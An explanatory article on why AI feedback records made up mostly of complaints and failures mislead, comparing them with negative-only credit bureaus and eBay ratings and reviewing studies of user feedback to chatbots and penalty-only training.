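# Training and oversight signals dominated by complaints and failures

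## What a failure-only record is

A failure-only record lists the bad outcomes of an activity and omits the good ones. Examples include a manufacturer's complaint file and a public register of bankruptcies. Credit bureaus in some countries store only missed payments and similar problems, while bureaus elsewhere also store on-time payments. Economists who study lending call the first kind of record negative-only and the second full-file. People who build or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) often work from negative-only records, such as user complaints about poor answers, reviewers' flags on outputs that break a rule, and public databases of reported harms.

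Suppose an AI assistant handles 10,000 requests in a month. In this invented example, 9,400 of its answers serve the user well and 600 do not, because they give a wrong date, contain broken code, or refuse a harmless question, for instance. Sixty of the 600 disappointed users complain, and another 94 people write to say thank you. The company's software forwards only complaints to the team that works on the assistant, so at the end of the month the team has only those 60 complaints to read.

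| | Someone reports it | Nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad outcome** | 60 complaints | 540 poor answers |
| **Good outcome** | 94 messages of thanks | 9,306 good answers |

The team's negative-only record fills one of the four cells, the 60 complaints. If the software also forwarded the thanks, the team would have a full-file record of user reports. That record would still be very incomplete, because nobody reported anything, good or bad, about the other 9,846 requests.

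Three quantities determine how many complaints arrive. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, here 10,000 requests. The harm rate is harms divided by exposure, here 6 percent. The reporting rate is the share of outcomes of a given kind that lead to a report, which in this case is 10 percent for bad answers and 1 percent for good ones. So:

complaints = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate for harms

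60 = 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.10

The team knows the 60, and it can look up the 10,000 in its own logs. It does not know the other two numbers. A harm rate of 1 percent with a reporting rate of 60 percent would also produce 60 complaints, and so would a harm rate of 60 percent with a reporting rate of 1 percent. If complaints double the following month, the assistant may have got worse, or twice as many people may have used it, or a designer may have moved the complaint button somewhere more visible. (The equation also assumes that every complaint is justified. In practice some users object to answers that were correct.)

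### How a credit bureau works

A credit bureau collects information about borrowers from many lenders and supplies it to lenders considering a new loan. Credit bureaus exist because lenders cannot easily tell who will repay, and applicants have a reason to make themselves look safer than they are. Turner and Varghese (2010), in *The Economic Consequences of Consumer Credit Information Sharing*, trace the idea to the mid-nineteenth century, when the American firm R. G. Dun exchanged information on businesses for some 40,000 subscribers and assessed "good moral character," among other things.

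The modern American version is more systematic. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) describes tens of thousands of firms that voluntarily send account data each month, mainly to three companies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). When someone applies for a loan, the lender obtains their file, usually with a credit score, which is a statistical estimate of the risk of default over the next 24 months. The lender then decides whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. Scoring models typically count a borrower as in default after three consecutive months of paying less than the required minimum, which the industry calls 90 days past due, whether or not the borrower eventually repays.

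Turner and Varghese define a negative-only credit bureau as one that stores late payments, defaults, debts in collection, bankruptcies, legal claims on property and sometimes a list of credit applications. They define a full-file bureau as one that also stores on-time payments, balances, credit limits and the age of each account. Their examples of negative-only countries in 2010 were Australia, New Zealand and France, and their model of full-file reporting was the United States.

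A negative-only credit file omits more than on-time payments. Negative-only bureaus often register a late payment only after 60 or 90 days, whereas full-file bureaus usually do so at 30, so the file also omits shorter delays. It omits existing debts too, so someone with five credit cards at their limits and no seriously late payment has a clean file. Turner (2010), in *The Consequences of Prohibiting Credit Inquiry Data in Chilean Credit Files*, points out that borrowers cannot repair a damaged file by paying on time, because it doesn't record on-time payments. Turner wrote for PERC, a research group that advocates fuller reporting, but this point follows from the definition of a negative-only file.

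A thin-file borrower is a person with little or no recorded credit history. The cut-off varies. Turner uses fewer than three accounts, while other researchers ask whether a scoring model can produce a score at all. By the scoring test the group is sizable even in a full-file country. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, calculate that 2.7 percent of American adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. A further 9.8 percent had a record that a commercial model could not score, because it held too little information or nothing recent. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) labels this second group, about 25 million people, "thin file". (Older publications give a much higher number for people with no record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's widely cited estimate for 2010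 was 11 percent, which Kambara and Luce correct to 5.8 percent.)

In a country where credit files contain only negative entries, a person who has repaid every loan for twenty years has the same empty file as a person who has never borrowed. Turner and Varghese note that the absence of negative entries may mean only that the person has no credit experience.

### Where AI failures get written down

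The most familiar channel is the rating button. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers of AI products, distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback. Users give explicit feedback deliberately, through a survey, a rating or a thumbs up or down. Developers gather implicit feedback from logs of behavior, such as how often people accept a recommendation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can produce a full-file record, but the record is negative-only if the team reads only the thumbs-down ratings. It is also negative-only if the product offers only a "report a problem" link.

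People also give feedback while talking with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind most current assistants. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) draws on a distinction between positive feedback, where the user praises the model's answer, and negative feedback, where the user signals that something was wrong with it. Here too, a developer can keep both kinds or only the negative feedback.

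Flagged outputs are answers that a human reviewer or an automatic filter has marked as breaking a rule, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon. A filter that scans all 10,000 of the assistant's answers can also count the ones it passed, which a complaint inbox can't do. A pass means only that the filter found no violation, so the answer may still have been useless. A developer who keeps the flags but deletes the count loses the exposure figure.

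Incident reports are accounts of more serious events. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment, so near misses count. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections, uses a similar definition but also includes alleged harms. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares it with AIAAIC, a database that also accepts controversies. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 entries and AIAAIC held 905. Both took submissions from anyone, had reviewers check them before publication, and offered no incentive to report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want governments to combine voluntary reports like these with mandatory reports and reports from citizens.

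Even the number of incidents is less reliable than it looks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor builds its entries from clusters of news articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that this monitor tends to capture composite stories alongside separate incidents, and that the AI Incident Database occasionally groups closely related events under one title. Relying on the press also leaves out incidents nobody covered, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its analysis of 1,901 incidents. A conversation in which nothing went wrong is not an incident under any of these definitions, so users of even a complete database would have to get data on exposure, meaning how much the systems are used, from somewhere else, most likely from the companies that run them.

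### How far the comparison with credit bureaus goes

Several people in AI have drawn the comparison to credit bureaus, mostly for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as purchases on someone's behalf. The most explicit is the vendor AlliGo, which titles its product page *The Credit Bureau for AI Agents*. AlliGo logs agents' failures, financial losses and patterns of risky behavior, which puts it close to the negative-only model. Experian, an actual credit bureau, announced a service that ties each agent to a verified consumer, along with a registry in which it scores agents on their behavior and other risk signals (Experian, 2026). theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* objects to such registries because a private company would hold the file, compute the score and offer no appeal. Its author has a commercial interest in an alternative, and the objection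 is more about who controls the file than what it contains.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a reputation score based on every interaction, including whether the agent finished its task on time. It adds "negative credentials", which are lasting cryptographic proofs of misbehavior. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the economists Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. They leave the question open because, in economic theory, lasting records support cooperation by letting future partners punish bad conduct, but erasing records can sometimes leave the parties better off.

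All of this work treats the agent as a party to transactions, as a credit bureau treats a borrower. If we extend the comparison to complaints about a chatbot's answers, it holds only for which outcomes enter the file, which stay out, and what a reader may conclude from an empty file. The percentages from lending do not transfer, because a missed payment is a fact about an account, whereas a thumbs-down is one person's opinion. Borrowers also know about the file and may pay on time because of it.

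The comparison with a full-file bureau is also inexact, because lenders routinely report on-time payments without the borrower doing anything, while a thumbs-up requires a satisfied user to make an effort. The assistant's full-file record would therefore contain only 94 of 9,400 good outcomes, when a participating lender would have reported nearly all of them.

### Judging a system and training it

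The team with 60 complaints can review them for themes, so that people can change the product, or feed them directly into the model as a signal. Google PAIR distinguishes these two uses. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* similarly distinguishes feedback used as a metric of performance from feedback used as training data.

If the team uses the complaints to judge the assistant, the empty cells of the table can badly mislead it about how often answers go wrong and whether this month was worse than last. Judging the assistant doesn't change it, though, and the 60 complaints may still point to 60 real faults that someone can fix. Training on the complaints changes how the assistant answers from then on, including in the thousands of cases that were going well. For training, an accurate count matters less than whether the complaints contain enough information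 to push the model toward good answers.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a large body of text. They then commonly train it further, as Hadfield and Koh describe, to choose outputs that human evaluators are predicted to score higher. A high score acts as a reward that makes the output more likely in future, while a negative score acts as a penalty that makes it less likely. Penalty-only training penalizes bad outputs and never directly rewards good ones.

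A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model is asked whether two medicines are safe together and has three possible answers: a wrong one (60 percent probability), a refusal (30 percent) and a correct one (10 percent). Each answer has an internal score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Under policy gradient, the simplest training rule, a signal *r* on one answer raises that answer's score by *r*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability, and lowers every other answer's score by *r* times that answer's own probability. The table gives the result of one large step.

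| | Wrong answer | Refusal | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After a penalty on the wrong answer (*r* = −1) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| After a reward for the correct answer (*r* = +1) | 41% | 28% | 31% |

Both signals make the wrong answer less likely, by similar amounts. Because probabilities must add up to one, the other answers gain whatever the wrong answer loses. After the penalty, nearly all of that gain goes to the refusal, because it was the more likely of the two alternatives. The numbers are only illustrative, since real training takes many small steps and changes parameters that also affect the answers to other questions. They also depend on the starting point. If the correct answer had started at 30 percent and the refusal at 10, the same penalty would have raised the correct answer to 44 percent, even though nothing in the training signal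 identified it as correct.

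## Who reports, and what silence means

The invented assistant's users complained about one bad answer in ten and thanked it for one good answer in a hundred. Real users' feedback is also lopsided, but the direction depends on how they give it. In most counts, comments typed during a conversation are overwhelmingly negative, while button ratings are mostly positive.

### Complaints in conversation

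In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) produced the count that later researchers have built on. They searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 language models, for messages in which a user reacts to the model's previous answer. They sorted these reactions into five categories and treated four as negative: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, or asks for clarification that the answer should have included. The fifth category is praise or thanks.

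One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations that ran beyond a single exchange and discarded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 contained feedback, for a total of 101 cases. Users rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, corrected the model 18 times, told it that it was wrong 13 times, and praised or thanked it 9 times.

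That makes 92 negative cases to 9 positive ones, or about ten to one. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few positive cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for praise as a share of all feedback is 5 to 16 percent, or between 5 and 20 negative cases for each positive one.

The ratio also depends on what counts as negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues concede that a request for clarification suggests the answer was on the right track. Without those 24 requests, there are 68 negative cases to 9 positive, or about seven and a half to one. They also expect such requests to become more common as models improve. If they do, a better model could receive more "negative" feedback than a worse one.

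They then had a language model search the whole collection. It extracted 173,859 cases of feedback from 115,312 conversations, with about 15 negative cases for every positive one. These counts are larger than those from the conversations the researcher read by hand, but less reliable. On the hand-read conversations, the model marked 134 passages, of which only 58 were real feedback (a precision of 43 percent), and it missed the other 43 real cases. If we also require it to pick the right category, precision falls to 28 percent.

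Among the cases it located correctly, the program never labeled praise as complaint. But many of its false alarms were ordinary follow-up questions. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?", which the program recorded as a request for clarification. Errors like this inflate the program's count of negative feedback, so the hand count is the better guide, even though it is small.

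Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users rarely thank a model because doing so achieves little, whereas correcting it may get them a better answer next time. For example, a user has to report broken code to get it fixed, but can close the window without comment once the code runs.

The count also excludes people who close the window after one answer, since feedback can only appear in a later message. Only about a third of the million conversations went past the first answer. The ten-to-one ratio therefore describes people who kept talking, many of them presumably because they had not yet got what they wanted. The data are old, too. More than half of the LMSYS conversations involved Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023.

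A more recent study, *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), found a similar imbalance among 372 professional developers at Google, who sent about 36,000 messages to a coding assistant over nine weeks. An automated classifier labeled about 7 percent of messages negative and 1 percent positive. It kept labeling pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate them from the developers' own words. When two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, the classifier's labels matched theirs in 85 percent of negative cases and 69 percent of positive ones. Nam and colleagues explain the imbalance much as Don-Yehiya's team does: users often need to clarify or refine a request to get a better response but rarely need to say anything positive.

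ChatGPT is an exception. OpenAI ran a classifier over roughly 1.1 million conversations to detect signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. In late 2024 it labeled about three interactions good for every one it labeled bad, and by mid-2025 the ratio was more than four to one. The ratio varied by task, from 1.7 for multimedia (such as making or changing images) and 2.7 for technical help to more than seven for self-expression, which includes talk about relationships and role play. This variation would account for some of the difference from Google's programmers, but not all of it, since good interactions far outnumbered bad ones even in technical help.

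The rest may come from the labels. People disagree about whether "now make it shorter" expresses satisfaction. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's methods, reports human agreement of 0.13 on the good-or-bad label, where 1 would be perfect. By comparison, two people deciding whether a message in the LMSYS sample contained feedback reached 0.65. The ChatGPT ratio is a reason to doubt that typed feedback is negative everywhere, but it is too unreliable to overturn the hand counts.

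### Ratings by button

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up in 79.8 percent of them, and the monthly figure had risen to 83.7 percent by October 2025. The researchers drew a nearly equal number from each full month, so the overall figure is an average across months, not across all ratings. They warn that users chose whether to rate, and may be most likely to do so when an answer was notably helpful or notably bad.

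Votes on a smaller product lean in the same direction, but less strongly. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an AI system that comments on research papers. Over thirteen weeks, it showed users 27,587 comments. Users voted on 690 of them (2.5 percent), with 407 votes up and 283 down.

Typing "that's wrong, use the other file" may get the user a better answer within seconds. Pressing thumbs down doesn't, so a dissatisfied user has no more practical reason to press a button than a satisfied one. This is an inference that nobody has tested directly, but it would explain why button feedback is not as heavily negative as typed feedback, and why people rarely use the buttons. The Google developers used their thumbs buttons on only 0.6 percent of messages, while the classifier found some sentiment in about 8 percent.

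The paper-review system had a button for marking a comment as resolved. Users resolved 24 percent of the comments they had voted up and 41 percent of those they had voted down. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* concludes that people were also using the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with, so a resolved comment is not necessarily one the author acted on.

A developer who mines conversations, by contrast, will tend to end up with something close to a negative-only record, even without discarding any praise.

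### Do the complaints help?

Researchers disagree about whether typed complaints can improve a model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first trained small models on about 8,400 answers that had earned praise. A human judge preferred the largest trained model to its untrained version 77 percent of the time, but the untrained version was easy to beat because it had never learned to hold a conversation. When the researchers trained the same model on randomly chosen conversations, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the result 75 percent of the time, against 78 percent for the model trained on praised answers. Adding answers that users had called wrong, as examples to avoid, raised the win rate by only another one to four points, depending on the judge.

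*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* is more skeptical. Its New York University team labeled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback. Praise was rare and not always a sign of a good response, since some LMSYS users tried to talk models into breaking their safety rules and congratulated them when they did. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback, because they made up less than 3 percent of responses in every group the team examined.

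The team then tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to 20,000 questions at a time. In one condition it saw the user's complaint about the original answer, and in the others it saw only the question. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, a collection of longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores for the WildChat data (higher is better):

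| Trained on | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Complaints gave the best results on the short questions but, among the new answers, the worst results on the hard ones, where Vicuna scored below its starting point. The team suggests that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may stop following the stated instructions. Encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticized ones, with no rewriting, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

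Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which argues that complaints do fix answers and that automated judges fail to notice. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and planted four kinds of fault in each, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential step. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a complaint explaining the fault and once without. A larger model removed 95.6 percent of the faults with the complaint and 86.3 percent without it. A smaller model removed 77.9 percent with it and 42.7 percent without. Simply saying that something was wrong raised the rate by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

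They repeated the exercise with 1,000 real complaints. The larger model resolved 89 percent of the issues when it saw the complaint and 70 percent when it didn't. The smaller model resolved 53 and 26 percent. For the cases where only the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, they asked an automated judge to choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The judge chose the fixed answer in only 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller, though a competent judge should have chosen it nearly every time. Further analysis of the planted faults suggests that the judge gave too much credit to changes of style.

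The experiment with planted faults is convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and human checks agreed well with the automated ones (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance). The results on real complaints are weaker, with human agreement of only 0.24. The automated check was also based partly on whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which favors revisions written with the complaint in view. And the researchers had first excluded more than half of the real complaints as matters of personal preference, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

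Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers without training a model, though they expect the result to carry over to training. Biased judging could account for part of the poor WildBench scores, since GPT-4 did the scoring. But GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, with the same instructions, and favored models trained with complaints in three of four comparisons. The safest conclusion is that a complaint contains information about the answer it concerns. It is still unclear whether training on thousands of complaints makes a model better in general.

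### What can be inferred from silence

Whatever the complaints are worth, nearly every outcome passes without one. Let *b* be the share of outcomes that are bad, *r* the reporting rate for bad outcomes and *s* the reporting rate for good ones. Among all outcomes, a share *b*(1 − *r*) is bad and silent, and a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) is good and silent. The chance that a silent outcome was bad is the bad part divided by the whole:

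P(bad | no report) = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)]

Take another invented assistant that handles 10,000 requests and gets 500 of them wrong. Its users send 150 complaints and 10 messages of praise.

| | Reported | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad outcome** | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| **Good outcome** | 10 | 9,490 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 160 | 9,840 | 10,000 |

Here *b* is 5 percent, *r* is 30 percent and *s* is about 0.1 percent. The record is 94 percent negative, although 95 percent of the outcomes were good. The formula gives 350 / 9,840, so 3.6 percent of the silent outcomes were bad, compared with 5 percent of all outcomes. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a good outcome, but 350 of the 500 failures, or 70 percent, went unreported.

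Whether silence suggests a good or bad outcome depends only on which kind people report at a higher rate. Silence multiplies the odds that an outcome was bad by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*), where *r* is the reporting rate for bad outcomes and *s* is the rate for good ones. If people report bad outcomes at a higher rate, that factor is below one and silence is evidence that the outcome was good. If they report good outcomes at a higher rate, silence is evidence that it was bad. If the rates are equal, silence carries no information about the outcome.

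When both rates are tiny, the factor is close to one, whichever rate is larger. Suppose that 30 percent of the paper-review system's 27,587 comments were bad and every vote was justified. Then users voted down 3.4 percent of the bad comments and voted up 2.1 percent of the good ones. Of the comments without a vote, 29.7 percent were bad, so the designers would have learned almost nothing from the absence of a vote.

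In practice *r* is usually unknown, so, as with the first assistant's 60 complaints, the same record is compatible with very different assistants:

| If users report this share of bad outcomes | Bad outcomes in total | Bad outcomes among the silent | Share of silent outcomes that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 30% | 500 | 350 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 13.7% |
| 3% | 5,000 | 4,850 | 49.3% |

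The record is the same in every row, 94 percent negative, so the team can't learn which row it is in by reading the complaints more carefully. It needs to find out how some of the silent cases turned out, for instance by auditing a random sample.

At least one rough measurement of *r* exists for chatbots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at earlier labels on 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, which recorded 48 errors by the chatbot and only 11 negative reactions from users. Even if every reaction concerned a different error, users objected to at most 23 percent of the errors. The earlier labeling scheme had a category for users who ignored a mistake and carried on. Don-Yehiya's team left it out of their own scheme because recognizing such a case requires knowing that the answer was wrong, which the user's words alone don't show.

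People may well object more often now. The researchers found over twice as much negative feedback in the newer LMSYS conversations, and thought users had come to expect more. So complaints can increase because users expect more, even if the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

A single value of *r* also hides differences between types of failure, some of which are much easier to notice than others. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. Suppose that 200 of the 500 failures in the example were obvious, like code that crashes, and users complained about 140 of them. The other 300 were subtle errors that few users could spot, and only 10 drew complaints. The totals are the same as before, but the subtle errors make up 60 percent of the failures, 7 percent of the complaints and 83 percent of the unreported failures.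 If the team works through its complaints in order of frequency, it will fix the crashes first and may never get to the subtle errors.

The formula also assumes that something happened in every silent case. The company can confirm this from its logs, but a file of bad outcomes alone would not be enough. Chilean lenders had only such a file, so they could not tell good payers from people who had never borrowed. Public incident databases have the same gap, and the choice of which harms to record adds further biases.

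### Three ways to code silence

A developer training a system on human reactions has to decide how to treat the cases that drew no reaction. The usual choices are to count them as successes, leave them out, or infer what silence means from the habits of the person giving the feedback. Each choice assumes something about *r* and *s*.

Counting silence as success assumes that people report every failure, so that *r* equals one. This is most plausible when someone is watching all the time and can step in. Roboticists often train robots with a supervisor who takes the controls when the robot is about to do something wrong and otherwise leaves it alone. Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, treated a takeover as evidence that the robot's situation or action was not good enough, and the absence of one as evidence that both were acceptable. In a driving task, their system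 learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of human control.

The supervisor's silence in such a setup means the behavior is good enough, but not necessarily the best. A driver with a hand near the wheel will let the car drift a little before correcting it. People also react late, so the behavior just before an intervention was probably already bad.

In *RLIF*, Luo and colleagues (2023) relied only on human interventions. Their robot received a penalty whenever the human stepped in and a score of zero the rest of the time, so this is a form of penalty-only training. The human doesn't need to be good at getting the robot out of trouble, but does need to recognize it and reliably step in.

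For the invented assistant, counting silence as success would mislabel 350 failures as good answers. That is only 3.6 percent of the silent cases, and many training methods can tolerate that much error if it is spread at random. But these errors would probably be concentrated among the mistakes that users can't see, and the training data would consistently label those wrong answers as good.

Leaving out the silent cases is standard practice with ratings and extracted complaints. For training, this avoids false labels but discards nearly all the data. It is much worse for measuring quality, because it assumes that *r* and *s* are equal and that the reported cases are therefore typical. The assistant's true failure rate is 5 percent, but this assumption gives 94 percent. Counting silence as success gives 1.5 percent.

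The third approach starts from the observation that people teach differently. Suppose a learner gets half of its attempts wrong. One trainer punishes 90 percent of the wrong attempts and rewards only 10 percent of the right ones. By the formula, an attempt that this trainer doesn't respond to has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If another trainer punishes 10 percent of the wrong attempts and rewards 90 percent of the right ones, that chance is 90 percent.

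Loftin and colleagues built this idea into two learning algorithms in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) and extended it in *Learning Behaviors via Human-Delivered Discrete Feedback* (2016). They asked volunteers to train a virtual dog over the internet. After each action, the volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Some volunteers rewarded correct actions and punished wrong ones. Others mostly gave rewards and did nothing after mistakes. Very few relied mainly on punishment. For a large group of these trainers, silence tended to mean that the dog had made a mistake, which is the opposite of what it means in a complaint inbox.

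One of the algorithms, SABL, assumes a pair of reporting rates. It keeps a probability for each behavior the trainer might be trying to teach and updates these probabilities after every reward, punishment or silence. The other, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits as it runs. Once explicit feedback has shown the right action in some situations, I-SABL can check whether the trainer's silences there followed right or wrong actions. It then interprets silences in other situations the same way.

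The researchers compared both algorithms with conventional ones that treat feedback as a number and either ignore silence or count it as zero. In the studies with volunteers, the algorithms that modeled the trainer's strategy learned the task faster. Results were similar with simulated trainers, including on tasks that required a sequence of actions.

This is good evidence that silence can be worth interpreting when one person is deliberately teaching one learner and gives plenty of explicit feedback. Chatbot users, however, are mostly trying to get something done, and many never rate anything. If users rate 0.6 percent of messages, a person would have to send more than 150 messages, on average, to produce one rating, so a developer could hardly estimate each user's habits from ratings alone. Typed reactions are more common and might be more useful for this.

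### Dissatisfied buyers on eBay

On eBay, a buyer's silence after a sale was a bad sign. Buyers can rate a seller positively, neutrally or negatively, and for years shoppers saw a score based on the share of ratings that were positive. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that this score was nearly useless for telling sellers apart, because the median was 100 percent and the average was above 99.

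It is unlikely that more than 99 percent of eBay sales went well. Many disappointed buyers left no rating, and they had reasons to keep quiet. Sellers could answer a bad rating by giving the buyer one until eBay stopped this in 2008, and even then they could still pester the buyer with messages.

In an invented example, 100 of a site's 1,000 sales are disappointing. Satisfied buyers leave a positive rating 65 percent of the time, and disappointed buyers leave a negative one 5 percent of the time. The site receives 585 positive ratings and 5 negative ones, so 99.2 percent of its ratings are positive. The other 410 sales get no rating, and 95 of them, or 23 percent, are disappointing, compared with 10 percent of all sales.

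Nosko and Tadelis therefore counted silence by dividing each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including unrated ones. The average seller scored around two-thirds, and scores varied widely. Many satisfied buyers also leave no rating, so the measure can't show whether a particular unrated sale went badly. It can still rank sellers if their customers are about equally inclined to leave praise when satisfied. In that case, if one seller's customers are silent far more often than another's, dissatisfaction is a likely reason.

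People who bought from sellers with low scores on the measure were less likely to return to eBay, even though most of them had never complained. In a large experiment, eBay then moved sellers with higher scores nearer the top of the search results for a randomly chosen group of shoppers. Those shoppers were more likely to buy again.

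## How well lenders predict default with and without repayment records

Researchers can test what a record loses by leaving out good outcomes more directly with credit files than with eBay ratings. They can take full-file records, delete everything a negative-only bureau would not have stored, and measure how much worse the predictions of default become. The American economists John Barron and Michael Staten did this in 2000, and their results became the most commonly cited evidence in Australia's long argument over credit reporting.

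### Approvals and defaults

A credit score ranks applicants from most to least likely to repay. The lender picks a cut-off and approves everyone above it. Lowering the cut-off brings in more customers but also raises the share who default, because the added customers are riskier than those already approved. A better score places more of the future defaulters below the cut-off, so the lender rejects them.

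We can measure that improvement by how far the default rate falls if the lender keeps approving the same share of applicants, or by how many more people it can approve at its current default rate.

PERC's *Economic Impacts of Payment Reporting Participation in Latin America* (2007) describes Barron and Staten's comparison. They took a random sample of anonymized American credit reports from Experian and fitted a model to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within 24 months. Then they deleted the entries that Australian law kept out of credit files, fitted a second model to what remained, and checked both models against what the borrowers had done. A lender with only negative records would design its scores around them, so running the reduced files through the first model would probably have exaggerated the loss of accuracy.

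The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) reviewed the results in 2008 during an inquiry into privacy law. The figures below for 60 percent approval and 4 percent default come from the ALRC's *Empirical studies*. The figures for 3 percent default come from *Credit Impacts of More Comprehensive Credit Reporting in Australia and New Zealand* (Turner, Walker and colleagues, 2012).

| | Negative-only model | Full-file model |
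|---|---|---|
| Default rate if the lender approves 60% of applicants | 3.35% | 1.9% |
| Approval rate if the lender accepts 3% defaults | 39.8% | 74.8% |
| Approval rate if the lender accepts 4% defaults | 74% | 83% |

Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans. A lender that approves 60 percent of them would see about 2,010 defaults with the negative-only model and 1,140 with the full-file model. A lender that aims for a 4 percent default rate would make 74,000 loans with the negative-only model and 83,000 with the full-file model. Its total defaults would rise from 2,960 to 3,320, so fuller records do not necessarily reduce the number of people who default.

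The ALRC also writes that, at a 4 percent default rate, lenders using the Australian variables would serve 11,000 fewer consumers per 100,000 applicants. But the approval rates in its footnote, 83 and 74 percent, imply a difference of 9,000. The discrepancy probably arose because 74 is about 11 percent less than 83, and someone turned this relative drop into a count of applicants.

The benefit also depends heavily on the target default rate. Approvals rise by 35 percentage points at a 3 percent default rate but by only 9 points at 4 percent. With the negative-only model, a lender that insists on a default rate of 3 percent rather than 3.35 percent must turn away another fifth of all applicants, approving 40 percent instead of 60. PERC's publications tend to quote the 3 percent comparison, which makes the missing repayment records look far more valuable than the 4 percent comparison does.

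### Which entries help

Barron and Staten deleted more than on-time payments. In 2007 they tested an intermediate record at the request of the Australian Finance Conference, an industry association. It listed accounts in good standing or paid off, but omitted current balances and card credit limits. At a 60 percent approval rate, the default rate with this record was 2.46 percent.

If the two exercises are comparable, the intermediate record closed about 60 percent of the gap between 3.35 and 1.9, and the remaining 40 percent came largely from balances and limits. Some of that information is negative, since a card at its limit is a warning sign. Full-file bureaus also record short payment delays that negative-only bureaus ignore, and these often precede serious ones, according to Turner and colleagues.

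A full-file record improves predictions partly by adding milder negative information. The simulations are therefore an imperfect guide to what an AI developer would gain by keeping its users' praise as well as their complaints, because messages of thanks contain nothing like a credit card balance or a payment that arrived 30 days late.

### Simulations in Australia and Brazil

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1.8 million Australians who had applied for credit in 2008 and 2009. Dun & Bradstreet Australasia, a credit bureau that stood to sell the new scores, funded the work and assembled the data. Several large lenders and a telecommunications company supplied up to two years of payment histories, which the bureau merged with its existing negative records. The merged records still did not include balances.

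An applicant counted as bad if, within 12 months, they fell 90 days behind or had a default, court judgment or bankruptcy on file. About 9 percent did. If a lender approved 60 percent of applicants, the default rate was 3.5 percent with the negative-only model and 1.9 percent with the fuller model. A lender that accepted a 3 percent default rate could approve 70 percent more applicants with the fuller model than with the negative-only one, and a lender that accepted 4 percent could approve 27 percent more.

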